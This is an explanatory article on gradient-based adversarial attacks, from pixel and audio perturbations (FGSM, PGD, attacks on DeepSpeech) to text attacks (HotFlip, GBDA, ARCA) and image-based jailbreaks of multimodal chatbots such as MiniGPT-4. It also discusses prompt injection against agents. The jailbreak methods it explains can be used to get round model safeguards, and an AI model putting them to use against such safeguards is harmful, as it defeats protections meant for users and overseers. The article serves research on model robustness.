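# Why gradient attacks are stronger on images and sound than on text

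## How models take in text, images and sound, and what a gradient attack is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has optimised to make a machine-learning model produce a chosen output. The first widely studied ones were photographs with small changes to their pixels, which image classifiers mislabelled. Later examples include recordings that fool speech recognisers and text that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to slightly raise or lower each number in a photograph or recording file. With text, the attacker can only swap one piece for another, and has to search for swaps that work. Largely for this reason, attacks on images and sound have tended to succeed more often than attacks on text.

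### From a file to a sequence of vectors

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, takes in a sequence of vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) and returns a score for every piece of text that could come next. An earlier step must turn letters, colours or sounds into those vectors.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common method starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges neighbouring ones into longer pieces, so a frequent word is one token and a rare name is several. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a token covers 4.35 bytes of English on average, according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026). *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) counts 248,077 tokens in the Qwen3.8 vocabulary.

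Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up one row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token from then on. The numbers are only labels. For example, the 256 single-byte tokens are numbered 0 to 255 in Qwen's vocabulary and 22 to 277 in the vocabulary of another model, MiniCPM5-2B.

One can also write the fetch as a multiplication of the table by a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The result is the same row. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) relies on this form because the multiplication also works for mixtures, such as 0.6 of one token and 0.4 of another. Tokenizers never produce such mixtures, so an attacker who uses them must eventually go back to whole tokens.

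*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical vision-language model as having three parts: a vision encoder that extracts features from the image, a projector that maps those features into the language model's embedding space, and the language model. A model with this design is adapter-based, meaning that the projected features enter the language model as continuous vectors alongside the text embeddings.

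Google's Gemma 3, for example, takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, which is about 2.4 million numbers at three colour values per pixel. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Gemma 3's encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches, computes a vector for each, averages these down to 256 vectors and projects them linearly to the language model's width. Projectors vary between models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model whose projector was a single trainable matrix. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of features into one vector.

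Models take in sound the same way. A recording is a waveform, a list of samples, often 16,000 per second. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the audio model first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder and a small connecting network then turn the spectrogram into one vector for every 0.08 seconds (1,280 samples), or 12.5 vectors a second. The language model takes in these vectors just as it does text embeddings. Mistral AI's speech model, described in *Voxtral* (2025), also uses 12.5 vectors a second but has a different encoder.

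For an attacker, the important difference between text, images and sound is whether the whole path from input to output is differentiable. A calculation is differentiable if a tiny change in its input produces a tiny change in its output, at a rate that can be calculated. Every step from pixel or sound sample to projected vector is differentiable, and so is every step inside the language model up to its output scores. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a fully differentiable path from the pixels of an image to a language model's output scores. The text path has one step that is not differentiable, the table lookup, but every step from the embedding onward is differentiable.

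Strictly speaking, pixels are discrete too, since an ordinary file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. But those numbers are ordered and finely spaced. Rounding 120.4 to 120 costs an attacker almost nothing, whereas rounding a mixture of two tokens to one of them can undo the whole attack. The vectors that come out of an image encoder also need not coincide with any row of the embedding table, so an image can feed the language model vectors that no typed text would ever fetch. (Early-fusion models, which turn images and sound into discrete tokens before the language model reads them, bring the lookup back.)

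### Loss, gradient and the first words of a reply

Training a model and running a gradient attack on it use the same mathematics. Both begin with a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from a target output. For language models, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target token. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and about 6.9 if it is 0.001.

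The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that somebody is free to change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number alone went up a little. In training, the free numbers are the model's weights, and each step moves them slightly against the slopes:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct answer and η for a small step size. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, explain the attacker's version: hold the weights constant, take the gradient with respect to the input, and change the input instead. With t for the output the attacker wants, the step becomes

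x ← x − η · ∇x L(θ, x, t)

For the Gemma image, one backward pass gives all 2.4 million slopes and takes roughly as much compute as running the model a few times. The attacker then shifts every colour value in the direction that, to a first approximation, helps the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in many small steps, checking after each one that the total change stays within a limit.

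Applying the same method to a token gives a gradient of zero, as Yefet and colleagues point out. One way round this is to take the gradient with respect to the embedding, move the embedding, and find the nearest row in the table, though that row may not be a good choice. Yefet and colleagues, who were attacking models that read computer programs, instead took the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which gives a slope for every entry in the vocabulary. They swapped in the most promising entry, checked whether the model's prediction had changed as desired, and repeated the process.

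A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping one token for another jumps from one row of the embedding table to another, so the slope only estimates the swap's effect. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used text attack, therefore uses slopes to shortlist swaps and then tests a sample of the shortlist on the model.

That leaves the question of what output to ask for. An attacker on a chatbot would like the whole reply to be harmful, but no single text counts as the harmful reply, and the model writes one token at a time, so judging a complete answer would mean generating all of it and then working backwards through as many passes as it has tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose a short target string and raised the probability that the reply would begin with it. With target tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

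L(x) = − Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | prompt, x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens, so a single pass can cover the whole string. Targeting the start of a reply works because a reply that begins harmfully tends to continue that way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists "affirmative starts", replies that open with a word like "Sure", among the usual objectives of optimised attacks.

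Still, the opening words are a proxy for the real goal, and sometimes a poor one. In a handful of Carlini and colleagues' text attacks, the model produced the target phrase and then retracted it, in one case by calling it a joke. These attacks counted as successes because the test checked only for the phrase.

### Access and success rates

Computing a gradient with respect to the input requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and read the replies has black-box access. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also includes knowledge of the training data, which a gradient attack doesn't need.

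NIST defends assuming white-box access, even though the best-known commercial models keep their weights private, because a defence should face the worst case. White-box access to one model can also help an attacker target another, since some adversarial inputs work on both. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies publish the speech model they sell or a close relative of it.

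The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives an output that the test counts as a success. This rate depends partly on how many replies the test allows per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%. GCG had received one reply per harmful request. The rival method had received 392, generated under varying settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. With 392 replies, a request that works one time in a hundred will work at least once about 98% of the time.

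They then sent each unaltered harmful request to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times with very random sampling, and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of the requests without any attack. The judge that decides which responses count as successes also makes errors. In their worked example, two systems each truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

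These problems affect any comparison between text and images. If an image attack is tested at every step until one reply succeeds, while a text attack is judged on a single reply at the end, part of the gap between them comes from how successes are counted.

### Budgets that do not convert

An attacker with no limits could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, and the new label would not reveal a weakness in the model. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the input. For pixels, the budget, written ε, usually applies to one of two measures of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

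L∞ and L2 budgets allow quite different changes. For the Gemma image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 2.4 million values move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. The largest such change has an L2 length of about 49. An L2 budget of 49 would also let the attacker change some 2,400 values from black to white, making a small but obvious patch, and leave the rest of the picture alone.

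For sound, the common measure compares the peak amplitude of the change δ with that of the recording x, in decibels: 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|). A change that peaks at a hundredth of the recording's peak measures −40 dB, and one that peaks at a tenth measures −20 dB. A token can't be changed slightly, so the budget for text is the number of tokens that the attacker may insert or replace. Carlini and colleagues allowed 30, which would be about 130 characters if they formed ordinary English, though optimised tokens rarely do.

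Text attacks can't be given the same budget as image or sound attacks, because the limits measure different things. Pixel and decibel limits approximate what a person would notice. A token limit only restricts length, and a reader notices 30 tokens of gibberish at once. If the budgets were matched by how noticeable the changes are, the text attacker could change almost nothing.

One could instead give the image and text attacks the same number of possible inputs. If each colour value can move up to eight steps up or down, it has 17 options, which comes to nearly ten million bits of choice over the Gemma image. A text attacker with Qwen3.8's vocabulary would need around 549,000 tokens to have as much choice, more than twice what Qwen3-VL can read at one time. This kind of matching also ignores how many of the possible inputs would work. In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues put no real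 limit on the image and reported its final L2 distance from the random picture it started as.

### The user and the stranger

How tight a budget ought to be depends on who is attacking. Carlini and colleagues separate two cases. In one, the user of a chatbot is trying to get round its refusals, which is what people call a jailbreak. This attacker controls the entire message and has nobody to hide from, so a picture of pure static will do as well as a doctored photograph. In the other, the user is honest, and a third party has tampered with something that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email. Instructions hidden in such material, which the model then follows as if its user had given them, are a prompt injection. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users.)

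Prompt injection matters most for agents, because a hijacked agent may send its user's files to somebody else, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces text for the person who asked for it. A multimodal agent is a model that sees screens or hears speech and acts through tools, clicks or commands. Ordinary open models are now trained both to perceive and to act in these ways. Qwen3-VL's training data include recorded interactions with graphical interfaces, and Voxtral can call software functions directly from a spoken request.

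The stranger's task is much harder than the user's, though. For sound, Chen and colleagues specify that the attacker can alter only the recording, cannot see or influence what the user will ask about it, and must keep the user from noticing the change. The success rate from a jailbreak test in which the attacker controls the whole input and can add unlimited noise is therefore poor evidence of how often a stranger's file would take over an agent.

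Most published measurements are of jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues list nine earlier attacks on audio-language models, and eight of them assume that the attacker is the user. The ninth was a proof of concept on two models, and its changes to the sound were plainly audible.

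## 2013–2018: Gradient descent on pixels and sound samples

Research on adversarial examples for deep networks began with image classifiers, which pick one label for a picture from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a picture a particular wrong label. For a picture x with values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that would

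minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

A label either changes or stays the same, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) therefore used the classifier's loss instead and minimised c·|r| + L(x + r, l), where x is the image, r is the change to it, l is the label the attack aims for, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. It did this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

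"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2013) reported an adversarial version of every picture tried, on every network studied. Small changes made AlexNet, a leading classifier of photographs at the time, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion (the root mean square of the changes) was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

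Random noise did far less damage than optimised changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the pictures hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network might amplify small changes this much. They calculated upper bounds, between 2.75 and 11, on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can enlarge a change to its input. Multiplied together, the bounds allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. But a high upper bound doesn't prove that harmful changes exist or explain why they are so easy to find. Szegedy's team guessed that adversarial pictures lie in tiny, improbable pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every ordinary picture.

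### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that needs no pockets. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, whatever happens to the other inputs. The most that input i can add is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by raising the input by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. So the best change overall is δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

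ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The budget caps the change to each input at ε, so this total grows with the number of inputs.

A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has n = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and each input can change by at most ε = 8/255, one input can add only about 0.00003 to the score, but all of them together can add about 4.7. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of ε · 0.001 · √n, or about 0.012. Matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight therefore moves the score √n times as far as a typical random choice, or about 388 times here.

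Suppose the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat rather than a dog, and the classifier rates the original picture 90% likely to be a cat. An attack that lowers the score by 4.7 makes the classifier rate the picture 93% likely to be a dog. A typical random change of the same size to the pixels would leave the rating at 89.9% or 90.1% for a cat.

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but near any given picture one can treat it as one, with the slopes of the loss as the weights. That gives an attack in a single step:

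x ← x − ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. Their version adds the step, using the loss for the correct label, because they only wanted the classifier to make a mistake. The method is exact on a plain linear classifier. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after a change of ε = 0.25. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A deep network mislabelled 89.4% of digits changed in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

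The attacker can change every pixel at once because one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel, and each slope stays roughly right while the other pixels move a little. This linear approximation drops every term that multiplies two of the changes together. At ε = 8/255 each of these products is below 0.001, but 150,528 inputs form about 11 billion pairs, so the sum of the dropped terms may not be negligible.

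Engineers build networks out of nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, which is one reason to expect the errors in the gradient's linear approximation to stay small. The most common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs where the same units are passing numbers through, and bends only at the borders between regions.

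In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made adversarial versions of 1,000 test pictures from each of two standard sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They then measured the network's raw score for the target label along the straight line from each picture to its adversarial version. The score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

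*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues against the linear explanation. It reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions, and that there are more borders between regions in the direction of the gradient sign than in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, in which the whole neighbourhood of a picture is one linear region. But a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight, which would fit the correlation that Carlini and Wagner found. For an attacker, the first gradient is a good guide for a short distance, after which it helps to calculate a new one.

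### Many small steps

A single step usually causes some mistake, but seldom the one the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner tested this on 1,000 photographs that Google's Inception v3 network had labelled correctly, out of a thousand possible labels. A single step could always produce some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen one only 2% of the time. Taking many small steps of the same kind raised that to 99%, and their own attack, which also searched for the smallest change that would work, reached 100%. These rates count every success, however large the change, but the changes made by the two repeated attacks were small, averaging 0.01 and 0.006 on the scale from 0 to 1.

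Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the repeated attack that became standard, largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture x₀ and repeats four operations:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value in the current picture x.
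2. Move every value by a small step α against the sign of its slope: x ← x − α · sign(∇x L(θ, x, t)).
3. Clip each value to the budget, so that it lies between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε.
4. Clip each value to the valid range, from 0 to 1.

Suppose an attack has a budget of eight pixel levels, a step size of two and no random start, and the gradient keeps showing that higher pixel values help the attack. A pixel that starts at 120 moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the budget limits it to 128. A pixel that starts at 250 moves to 252 and 254, then stops at 255, because the image file can't store 256 even though the budget would allow it. If the gradient for either pixel later changes sign because other pixels have changed, that pixel moves back down.

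When only the sign of the slope is used, a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a large slope. This is right under an L∞ budget, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Mądry and colleagues add that using the sign makes the step size easier to choose. To train their CIFAR-10 network, they used seven steps of two under a budget of eight, so a pixel could travel 14 in total, enough to reach the edge of the budget and come partway back.

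Clipping takes very little computation, because both limits apply to each value separately. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) writes the two clips as a single projection onto the pictures that satisfy both limits. Clipping can still interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the picture in a way the optimiser doesn't account for. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real number w, and optimising w instead.

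PGD follows the slope of a network's loss, so it could get stuck at a local maximum far below the highest one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each picture, the runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final loss was nearly the same every time, with no outliers. An attacker can therefore start almost anywhere, and running the attack again seldom gives a much better result.

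They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though a few isolated and much better solutions might exist that gradients don't lead to. Their evidence came from small images and L∞-bounded changes. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its type.

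The extra steps matter less when the network has no defence and the attacker will accept any wrong answer. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a single step with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second copy of a network on the first one's output probabilities, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time against it. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, does lower attack success rates.

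### Rounding to 256 levels

These attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, so the attacker has to round the result before saving it as an image file. Rounding would change nothing in the linear example above, because the pixel values start as whole numbers and the best change moves each one by exactly eight steps, so they remain whole numbers.

If the result did contain fractions, rounding would move each value by at most half a step. Some of these moves would help the attacker and others would hurt, and their combined effect on the score would typically be about 0.0004. Even if all 150,528 moves hurt the attacker, they would reduce the 4.7 by only 0.3.

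Rounding becomes a problem when the changes are tiny. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, and if a value moves by only one or two steps, the half step that rounding can add or remove is a large part of that change. Carlini and Wagner solved the problem in real numbers, rounded the answer, and checked whether the image still got the target label. If it didn't, they changed one pixel value at a time until it did. This repair never failed, and all their success rates are for images with whole-number pixel values.

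Researchers could get a chosen label for some photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. The average change needed for a randomly chosen label was a little larger, about one and a half pixel-value steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made Google's GoogLeNet classifier give a photograph a wrong label, though not one chosen in advance, with a single gradient-sign step about the size of the lowest bit.

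Sound samples allow even finer changes than pixels, since a 16-bit sample takes one of 65,536 values. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, a change 31 decibels quieter peaks at about 280 levels, so rounding each sample by up to half a level hardly matters. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier by changing only the least significant bits of some samples in each clip. They got the label they wanted 87% of the time without using the classifier's weights.

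Discreteness alone can't explain why text is harder to attack, because pixel values are discrete too. An attacker can repair an image with small corrections after rounding its pixel values, but has no small correction to make when the optimized input falls between two tokens.

### Any sentence from any recording

At first, speech recognition looked harder to attack than image recognition. The best targeted attack could only make a system transcribe a phrase as another that sounded similar, and other methods could only synthesise new sounds, not alter an existing recording. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) removed both limits by applying gradient descent directly to the samples of the recording. At 16,000 samples a second, a 15-second clip gives the attacker 240,000 numbers to adjust, more than the 224-by-224 picture has. By the linear argument, choosing the sign of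 each change well would have about 490 times the effect of choosing signs at random.

Their target was DeepSpeech, in the version published by Mozilla. It cuts a recording into 50 frames a second, converts each frame into frequencies, and gives every letter, the space and a special blank symbol a probability for each frame. To get a transcript, a decoder looks for the most probable phrase after merging repeated symbols and deleting blanks. Many frame-by-frame sequences reduce to the same phrase, depending on where each letter starts and how long it lasts. The usual training loss, called CTC, adds up the probabilities of all these sequences and takes the negative logarithm of the total. The attackers could calculate the gradient of this loss all the way back through the network and the frequency conversion to the samples. With x for the recording, δ for the change and t for the phrase they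 wanted, they solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here dBₓ(δ) is the peak of the change relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels. The attack began with a high limit τ and lowered it after each solution until it could find no more.

The test used 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets for each. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the target transcript. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the added sound peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, but attacks averaged a few minutes each when ten ran together.

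Carlini and Wagner didn't fix a loudness limit in advance, so the 100% success rate has to be judged alongside how loud the changes were. The 95% interval for loudness ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the added sound peaks at 18% of the recording's peak. They called the changes nearly inaudible. But *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which Carlini co-wrote, says that people could easily notice the changes in earlier targeted speech attacks.

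Besides replacing one sentence with another, the attack could make DeepSpeech transcribe 50 characters per second of audio, the most its frames allow, with a mean distortion of −18 dB. It could also make DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech at −20 dB, though this took four times as many optimisation steps. Removing speech from the transcript was easiest and took less than −45 dB of distortion. Longer targets needed more distortion, about 0.1 dB for each extra character.

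The CTC loss keeps optimizing every letter of the target phrase, including letters the model already transcribes correctly. Mean distortion fell to −38 dB with a loss that stops optimizing each letter once it is the most probable one. This version was certain to work only against a simple decoder that takes the most probable symbol in each frame.

Single-step attacks, which work well on images, couldn't produce a chosen transcript. The loss at first fell faster along the gradient-sign direction than along the path to a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off far above the value needed for the chosen words. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the frequency conversion and the recurrent layers, which feed their output back into themselves at each frame and so make the system much less linear. Repeated gradient steps still succeeded every time, even though the linear argument doesn't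 describe this system. A usable slope at each point seems to matter more to an attacker than a nearly linear network.

However, random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech was enough to break the attack. The attackers could make their changes survive such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, or survive MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more. MP3 compression also has no useful gradient, so they ran the real compression when computing the output and treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This replacement for the true gradient is called a surrogate gradient. Each step was probably somewhat wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps.

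None of the examples still worked after a loudspeaker had played them to a microphone, so the 100% success rate applies only to recordings that reach the model as files. In 2019, Qin and colleagues hid the changes under louder parts of the recording, where the ear doesn't pick them up, and kept a 100% success rate on full sentences. A listening test confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Qin and colleagues also made changes that survived simulated room acoustics, which partly closed the gap between files and recordings played aloud.

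## June 2023: The first test of text and image attacks side by side

By 2018, attackers could use gradient descent to alter a photograph so that a classifier gave it almost any label they chose, or a recording so that a speech recognizer gave it any transcript. Text attacks were much weaker. In 2021, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* reported that image attacks routinely cut a classifier's accuracy to zero, while one of the best text attacks left a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model, with 10.6% accuracy on news articles. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on chatbots and found a much wider gap.

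### Text attacks up to early 2023

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. Like Yefet and colleagues' later attack on code models, their method uses the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors, here those of characters. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry of a vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

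∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Trying each swap on the classifier would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet. HotFlip then builds a set of swaps that work well together, keeping several promising partial sets at each step.

HotFlip made a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics choose the wrong topic for more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. Getting a wrong answer with 50% confidence required changing about 4% of the characters. The misspellings had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy at the same task fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

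Swapping whole words was harder than changing letters, because a misspelt word is usually still readable, but a different word can change the meaning of a sentence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, one or two swaps could fool a classifier on just 2% of the film-review sentences it had classified correctly.

GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), the method that the 2021 paper introduced, doesn't swap tokens one by one. It gives every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and feeds the model the matching mixture of embeddings:

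e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i, and e(j) is the embedding of token j. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities, while random noise and a sharpening parameter keep each mixture fairly close to a single token. At the end, the attack samples whole tokens from the probabilities until a sample fools the model. GBDA cut the BERT classifier's accuracy on the news articles to 2.5%.

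An attack on a classifier with four labels succeeds if it produces any of the three wrong ones. Attacking a language model is harder because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and the attacker usually wants particular ones. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) designed a search called ARCA for this harder problem in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. ARCA works through a prompt one position at a time. At each position, it uses gradients to rank every token in the vocabulary, runs the model on the top few and keeps the best. A single gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, so ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens.

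They tested ARCA on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with toxic phrases of one to three tokens as targets and prompts of two to eight tokens. On three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for an older swap-based method and 4% for GBDA. Those rates exclude phrases for which no method found a prompt in any run. Counting those phrases, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded.

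Jones and colleagues made this adjustment because GPT-2 might never write some phrases, whatever the prompt, and counting those against an attack would be unfair. But they had no way to tell such phrases from ones that all the attacks had missed.

### Thirty tokens against a chatbot

Jones and colleagues had put the attacker's tokens immediately before the model's output. A chatbot doesn't allow that, because its software puts markers between the user's message and the reply, and the user can't change them. Carlini and colleagues kept the markers. For each trial they took a harmless conversation from a public dataset, cut it off after a random number of rounds, and picked a toxic phrase of one to three tokens as the target. ARCA or GBDA could then choose 30 tokens, placed either before or after the user's question. The attack succeeded if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

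| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (not a chatbot) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat training, plus training against toxic replies) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looks robust in this test. When the attack tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, so safety training seems to account for much of Vicuna's robustness in that case. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna. A low success rate can therefore also occur because the attack has little influence on the reply when its tokens are far from it.

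### Test cases with a known answer

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. The second had happened many times with image classifiers, where stronger attacks broke defences that had passed their first tests. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

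For each test picture, Zimmermann and colleagues kept every layer of the defended network except the last. They trained a new last layer to separate slightly changed copies of the picture from copies changed by the full budget. If the new layer separated them perfectly, each fully changed copy was an adversarial example by construction. They then ran the defence's original attack on the modified network. The attacks behind 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

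Carlini and colleagues built an equivalent for text by brute force. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After some snippets, the next token is nearly always the same. For instance, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but it may produce a closing square bracket instead if the earlier text opened one just before the name. The rare token became the target, and the attack had to find earlier text that would make GPT-2 produce it.

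The researchers chose targets that about one sequence in a million would produce, and gave the attacks between two and 20 tokens. ARCA solved 11.1% of these test cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. A million random guesses on each test case would solve about 63% of them, so an attacker with enough computing time could have beaten ARCA without using gradients.

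On Vicuna, nobody knew whether any set of 30 tokens would work, so ARCA might have failed because no solution existed or because it missed one. The GPT-2 test cases always had a solution, so every failure there was due to the attack. An attack that misses nearly nine in ten existing solutions can't show that a model is robust, because it would often fail on a vulnerable model too.

However, the test cases don't show that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues built them only on GPT-2 because brute force takes so much computation, and reasoned that an attack that failed on an easy model was unlikely to succeed on a harder one. The 11.1% result also can't be used to estimate how often ARCA misses a jailbreak, because the targets were chosen to be rare. On the same GPT-2, with 30 tokens, ARCA had produced toxic phrases in 67% to 84% of trials.

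### The same goal, through pixels

In the third experiment, they gave chatbots that accept images the same kind of conversation and the same toxic phrases, but optimised a picture instead of the text. The picture began as random noise, and PGD changed it for up to 500 steps, stopping as soon as the attack succeeded.

The image attack succeeded every time on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 connects an image encoder to a copy of Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. So much the same language model that had resisted at least 92% of ARCA's text attacks produced the target phrase in every trial when the attack came through an image.

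The mean L2 distance between the starting and final pictures was 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 0.86 for LLaVA. If the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, these distances correspond to typical changes of 0.5 to 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the distances they report for the other models are about 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's.

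The adversarial images could get more than swear words out of a model. MiniGPT-4 declined to explain how to get away with murdering a neighbour, but answered when the question came with an adversarial image. The advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited ability.

### How much of the gap was real

This comparison set no effective limit on how much the attacker could change an image. The attack changed the images little, but they started as noise. The final images would therefore work for a jailbreak, but not for a third party who has to hide an attack in a normal-looking file. A toxic phrase in the reply is also weak evidence that the model would carry out a harmful request.

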